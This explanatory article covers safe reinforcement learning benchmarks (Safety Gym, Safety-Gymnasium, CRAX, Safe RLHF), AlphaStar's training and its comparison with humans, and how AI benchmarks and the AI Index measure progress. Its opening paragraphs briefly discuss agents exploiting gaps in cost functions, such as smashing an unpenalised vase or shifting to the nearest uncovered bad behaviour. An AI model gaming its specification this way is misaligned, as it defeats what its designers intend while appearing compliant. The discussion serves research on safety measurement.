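Constrained reinforcement learning still requires someone to decide what counts as a cost, and critics say it merely moves the problem of specifying goals from the reward to the cost function. For example, each of Safety Gym's level 1 Goal environments has a vase that the robot can hit without penalty, so an agent could smash it in every episode and still get a perfect safety score.

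Ray and colleagues replied that algorithms can learn costs from human judgments, as they already did with rewards. They also conjectured that safety rules would be easier to transfer from one job to another if they were separate from the goal, because a robot should avoid hitting people whatever it is building. They tested neither idea. Their results support LeCun's side of the Facebook argument to the extent that an algorithm can find the right weight for a safeguard somebody has already thought of. The results don't address Russell's worry about the gap between what designers write down and what they want.

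The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, covered Safety Gym in December 2019. Its reviewer, Flo, was "quite excited" and hoped that OpenAI's prestige would draw more machine-learning researchers to the subject. Flo also wondered whether the work would produce examples of agents that, when a constraint blocks one bad behaviour, switch to the closest bad behaviour that no constraint covers. Clark did not cover the release in his own newsletter, but OpenAI thanked him in its post for contributing to the discussion of safety measurement and policy there. OpenAI also suggested in the post that governments might one day base safety standards on such measurements.

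Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, argued that this method can never bring violations down to zero, because an untrained agent does not know the constraints and has to break them to learn them. Eliminating violations would take another source of information, such as a human overseer who steps in.

Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps. A run that met the limit on average throughout could still include 250,000 unsafe steps, and a Doggo run, which was ten times as long, could include 2.5 million. That many would be acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot working among people. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the kind of algorithms they tested must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They recommended research on agents that store past experience or build a model of their surroundings. Shah was unsure how relevant this work was to long-term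 safety, because he worried more about an AI system with goals of its own than about one that doesn't yet know what people want it to avoid.

### Later benchmarks

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) listed Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. By then, Safety Gym depended on simulator software that no longer received updates. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it with more robots, camera input and multi-agent tasks, and used the new version to compare 16 algorithms.

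Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the first assessment of CPO was too harsh. In four navigation tasks, CPO's cost was between 2 and 3.7 times the limit when they used OpenAI's code, but between 1.1 and 1.8 times the limit when they used their own. OpenAI's implementation or its settings were probably partly to blame. PPO-Lagrangian still did better overall, keeping within the limit in 14 of 20 navigation tasks, while CPO did so in only 8. However, PPO-Lagrangian's costs swung more widely than CPO's during training. A controller borrowed from engineering, which adjusts λ using past costs and how fast they are changing, reduced the swings.

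The newest successor, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), runs the whole simulation on graphics processors, which made it 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium at peak speed. It tested seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. The safest method was much the same as in earlier tests, and it was again weak on reward. PPO-Lagrangian kept within the limit in 96% of cases, more than any other method, but was the best safe method in only 2 of the 24. P3O was best in 8, but exceeded the limit in more than a quarter of cases. When agents had to work from camera images, none of the four methods tested learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

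Tomilin and colleagues also give reason to distrust fine-grained rankings of methods, including the 2019 rankings. Safety Gym's results came from three training runs per environment. In CRAX, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three runs and 22% with five. Changing one general training setting raised three methods' rewards on a pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, above the previous leader's.

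One of Safety Gym's better ideas, reporting the cost rate over the whole of training, had less influence. Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to do this because the harm in safe exploration happens during training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training in an appendix, but base their main results on the finished agent. Much of the field has therefore measured whether agents are safe by the end of training, which is easier to achieve than safety throughout it.

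### The same formula in language models

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues, including several of Safety-Gymnasium's developers, introduced a version called Safe RLHF. They collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness, and trained a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the language model then maximises the average of r − λ(c − d), where r is the helpfulness score and c the harmfulness score. This is Safety Gym's formula with learned costs, the combination Ray and colleagues had recommended.

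The limit still applies to the average cost, which is a problem when a single answer can do serious damage. Safe RLHF allows harmless answers to have negative costs. Suppose the limit is zero, 99 answers have a cost of −1 each, and one dangerous answer has a cost of 90. The average is −0.09, so the model meets the limit.

Later researchers have tried to fix this and other problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and replaces the simple average with a test that the model must pass with high probability. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF is also expensive, since it involves training a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian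 Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as it generates text. None of these methods can correct a cost model that misclassifies a harmful answer as harmless.

Some of the experiments are also very small. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a new constrained method to a language model with 70 million parameters, just over half the size of the smallest GPT-2. It is hard to infer much from that about the models companies now sell.

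Exploration is less of a problem for language models than in robotics, because a harmful answer during training hurts nobody if nobody reads it. But a model that can run programs or use the internet while it trains could still do harm.

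## How did AlphaStar, new benchmarks and the AI Index measure progress?

Safety Gym compared learning algorithms with one another. DeepMind measured AlphaStar against people, by entering it in the public rankings of StarCraft II.

In a StarCraft II match, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and require different strategies. A match takes about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and players see enemy units only when their own are close enough. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so it had almost no chance of finding a good strategy by trying actions at random.

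### Imitation and the league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) therefore began with imitation. They trained a neural network on 971,000 recorded matches to predict what a good human player would do next, then trained it further on 16,000 matches that very strong players had won. The network already ranked above 84% of human players.

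The agent then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It was penalised for straying from the human play it had learned to imitate, and in some matches it earned extra reward for following an opening from a human game. This kept it practising strategies that take a long time to learn. An agent that is good with ground troops, for example, will lose more often when it first tries aircraft. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, an agent that learned without human data ended up weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

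An agent that practises only against its current self can cycle through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps switching to whatever beats the last move. In the small experiment, an agent trained this way had a high rating but won an average of only 46% of games against its most difficult past version. Adding past versions to its practice opponents raised this to 71%.

DeepMind's solution was a league of current and past agents, in which an agent mostly met the past opponents it found hardest. In the standard version, an opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's win rate against it and p sets how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. With p = 1 and three invented opponents, the matches divide like this:

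| Agent's win rate | Weight | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 36% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 57% |

An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero, so the agent wastes no time on it.

The league's main agents tried to beat every other agent. Main exploiters played only against the main agents to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everybody. In the small experiment, adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. For the full system, DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days and saved nearly 900 versions of them.

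### Was the comparison with humans fair?

The final agents played 90 ranked matches on the European server and won 61.

| Race | Wins in 30 matches | Rating | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range. AlphaStar's average rating was in the top 0.15% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players, a group of about 135 people.

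Players had complained about an earlier contest in December 2018, when a preliminary version of AlphaStar won five matches against each of two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race. AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for what the game hides, while the professionals had to move a camera around.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed. In one match it averaged 180 actions a minute to Komincz's 270, and its peak was lower too. But Komincz peaked early on, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving new orders, while AlphaStar peaked in battle, where its actions mattered. In 14 cases AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat, and Korzekwa could not confidently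 say that any human had exceeded 400–450.

For the ranked matches, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and capped it at 22 actions in five seconds. This cap is looser than it sounds because, according to a DeepMind footnote, the game's own counter can count one such action as three, so the cap allows up to 792 a minute by that measure. AlphaStar's peak action rate was still lower than that of human players with all three races. Human peaks can be misleading, though, because a player can issue dozens of identical orders by holding down a key.

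The small experiment is better evidence, and suggests that the final AlphaStar did not depend mainly on speed, although the experiment pitted programs only against other programs. Vinyals and colleagues found that halving the cap barely changed the agent's rating (1,536 against 1,540), while doubling it reduced the rating to 1,411. They suspected that faster agents put their effort into fine control and learned fewer strategies. Wünsch had noticed something similar. He said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* that before the tighter limits, AlphaStar often won with a single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack.

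AlphaStar still differed from human players in that it received lists of units and their attributes instead of a picture, and could select units anywhere on the map. It was also handicapped, because it took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and could react late to a surprise, having decided in advance when to look next. Wünsch called the conditions "very fair", but he was a member of the AlphaStar team and an author of the paper.

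It is also debatable whether fast thinking is an unfair advantage. One player, commenting on a forum copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that people can click fast enough to control individual units but can't work out what to do in time. On this view, a program limited to human mouse speed would still make most of the same "inhuman" moves. If so, limiting its actions removes only part of its speed advantage. But working things out quickly is arguably part of what the game tests.

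The rating is weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against someone who had studied it. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the trial but did not know which matches were against AlphaStar. After 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of matches, and DeepMind began switching accounts to keep the trial blind, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and was not close to world-champion level. Komincz had beaten an early version that used a camera view by exploiting its poor handling of its units. A long series against professionals who could study the replays would have been a harder test.

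### MuZero and Hanabi

The newsletter covered two other game-playing systems. DeepMind's MuZero, in issue 174, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games with a single algorithm. Earlier systems of this kind planned ahead using rules supplied by their programmers. MuZero instead turns what it observes into an internal summary, predicts how each possible move would change that summary, and searches through the predicted futures. The summary needs only enough detail to predict good moves and their results, not enough to redraw the board or screen.

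MuZero matched its predecessors at the three board games and set records on many of the Atari games. But it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, which would not be visible in an average over all 57 games. Clark compared AI research to chip-making, where new designs alternate with more efficient versions of them. He counted MuZero as a new design and wondered what the efficient version would look like.

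Facebook's system, in issue 176, played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see different cards and can give each other only limited hints, so each player has to infer what a partner knows from what the partner does. One agent simulates how the game might continue and picks a move. Its partner works out which cards would have made that move sensible and uses this to choose its own move. The amount of computation grows so quickly that, for most of the game, Facebook used a simpler search in which only one agent searches.

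Facebook's Hanabi system played better than people. Clark was less interested in the game than in the finding that search can add a lot to what an agent has learned. But Facebook's method needs an accurate simulation of the game, which limits its use in less orderly settings. MuZero avoids this by learning its own model.

### When tests wear out

Researchers at Google and DeepMind had proposed Hanabi as a milestone for AI only in February 2019, so it remained a challenge for about ten months. Tests often became too easy in this way. Once most systems do well on a test, their scores no longer show which is better, and a system may have learned little beyond that test. Clark argued repeatedly that researchers should replace single tests with suites of varied tasks, as language researchers had done with GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. In issue 168, which covered a toolkit with eight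 card games, he predicted that researchers would also start testing game-playing agents on suites.

In issue 169 he applied the argument to computer vision. For years, researchers had compared vision systems by how well they classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. Google's Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) has 19 tasks, including recognising flowers, analysing medical and satellite images, counting objects and estimating distance. Google tested 16 methods, all already trained on ImageNet. The best averaged 73.6% with 1,000 labelled examples, and the top score with all the available data was 91.4%. ImageNet training helped less with medical images and with tasks about the layout of a scene, so a good ImageNet score did not reliably predict performance on these.

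Meta-World, in issue 171, did something similar for robotics, with 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pulling a lever or closing a door. The positions of the objects and goals vary. In the hardest version, an agent practises on 45 tasks and then has to learn new ones quickly. Most methods could learn the tasks one at a time but did badly when they had to learn many together. Clark thought robotics was close to its "ImageNet moment", when one impressive score would persuade many more researchers to enter the field.

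Facebook's Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), in issue 170, tests whether an agent can use written instructions. The agent reads a short document about an invented world, which lists the monsters on each team and the items that defeat them. It then receives an order such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest" and has to find the right monster and pick up the right item. A fairly standard network won about 25% of simple games. Facebook's model won 84% of them but only 66% of harder games, and people still did better. Clark suggested judging future attempts by their simplicity as well as their score, since Facebook had needed a complicated design. This is sensible because a design built for one test may be useless elsewhere.

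The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP), in issue 176, tests grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is correct, as in this invented example:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A language model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. It gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Here the sentences are the same up to the verb. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.02, and the remaining words are equally likely in both, the first sentence is three times as likely and the model gets the pair right. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The singular noun "cabinet" makes the example harder because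 it comes just before the verb, and BLiMP showed that distracting nouns like this cause mistakes.

GPT-2 was the best model the researchers tested. It scored 8 percentage points below people overall, but matched or slightly beat them in some areas of grammar. Clark pointed out that the researchers had used only the medium-sized version, so the gap may have been smaller for the largest one.

BLiMP's labels are mostly uncontroversial, because English speakers largely agree on whether "the keys is" is correct. Labels were the main problem with *The Liar's Walk*, because its "deceptive" walkers were volunteers following instructions. The researchers nevertheless suggested using such programs in railway stations and airports. More walks of the same kind would have made the accuracy figure more precise, but it still wouldn't have shown how well the program detects real liars.

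### Counting papers, people and money

The AI Index tries to measure the whole field. Clark was one of the ten authors of *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), and in issue 178 he picked out four figures:

- a 300% rise in peer-reviewed AI papers;
- an 800% rise in attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2012 to 2019;
- $70 billion of investment in AI worldwide in 2019;
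- 40 academics who moved to industry in 2018, up from 15 in 2012.

Clark gave no dates for the 300% rise in papers. According to the report's highlights, as reproduced in ICT.Moscow's *AI Index 2019*, it covers the 20 years from 1998 to 2018. The number of papers therefore quadrupled, growing about 7% a year. The NeurIPS rise covers only seven years and equals about 37% a year. Presenting the two percentages side by side without dates makes the growth in papers look much faster than it was.

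The investment figure is also hard to interpret because it combines venture capital, stock-market flotations and company takeovers, and a takeover may only transfer money from one set of owners to another. The number of papers doesn't measure their quality. China had published more AI papers a year than the United States since 2006, but American papers still had about 50% more impact, as measured by citations.

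The Index measured progress on language with GLUE and SuperGLUE. Clark asked Sam Bowman, a New York University researcher who had helped create both, what the results meant. Bowman replied that the field was solving hard tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up", which he didn't think had ever happened before. He added that nobody had yet solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". Suites of tests could evidently also become too easy to be useful, and their replacements might not reveal what the systems still lacked.

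Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist whose essay opened issue 171, had a practical answer to this sort of worry. He wanted researchers to stop arguing over whether a machine "genuinely" understands, decide which abilities they want in the next 5, 10 or 50 years, and measure those honestly. Clark called the tension between engineers and philosophers productive, though he thought it sometimes led to sideshows. But Bowman's difficulty remains, because researchers can't easily measure a weakness nobody has thought to test for.

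Nobody had properly checked the figure for Chinese research spending that van der Merwe corrected in issue 176. Even its lowest reading, $20 billion a year, was more than twice the top of CSET's range and ten times the bottom. CSET also found that most of the money went to applied work and little to basic research. The error mattered for policy because warnings like the US security commission's about American research funding depend partly on how much China spends. Van der Merwe called for more research into such basic assumptions about international competition.

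### Who got to NeurIPS

The organisers of NeurIPS 2019, held in Vancouver in December, expected 13,500 people, 41% more than the year before. Attendance is a reasonable guide to interest in the field, but it leaves out people who wanted to come and couldn't. In issue 173, Clark reported that Canada had again refused visas to African researchers. Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers, told the BBC that it knew of around 30 people who had so far been unable to enter the country. When a journalist asked Prime Minister Justin Trudeau about the same problem in 2018, he promised to look into it, but Clark concluded that nobody had followed up.

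Thirty people would barely change the total, but they could greatly affect how well the conference represented African research. Attendance is also a poor guide to what people went to discuss. In issue 175, van der Merwe told readers that only a few places remained at the AI Safety Unconference, which was in its second year and would run alongside NeurIPS on 9 December.

### Measuring AI in 2026

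Tests now become too easy for AI models even faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the 2026 model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI described these scores as the limit of what the tests can measure.

Like RTFM, ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to find its way around an unfamiliar environment. It also measures the model's efficiency by comparing the number of actions it takes with a human baseline, which is a more demanding comparison than a win rate alone. Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels.

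Some testers now give models ordinary work instead. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They concluded it was a fully capable AI engineer. Trials like this are closer to what an employer wants to know, but their results are harder to compare because each tester uses different tasks and standards.
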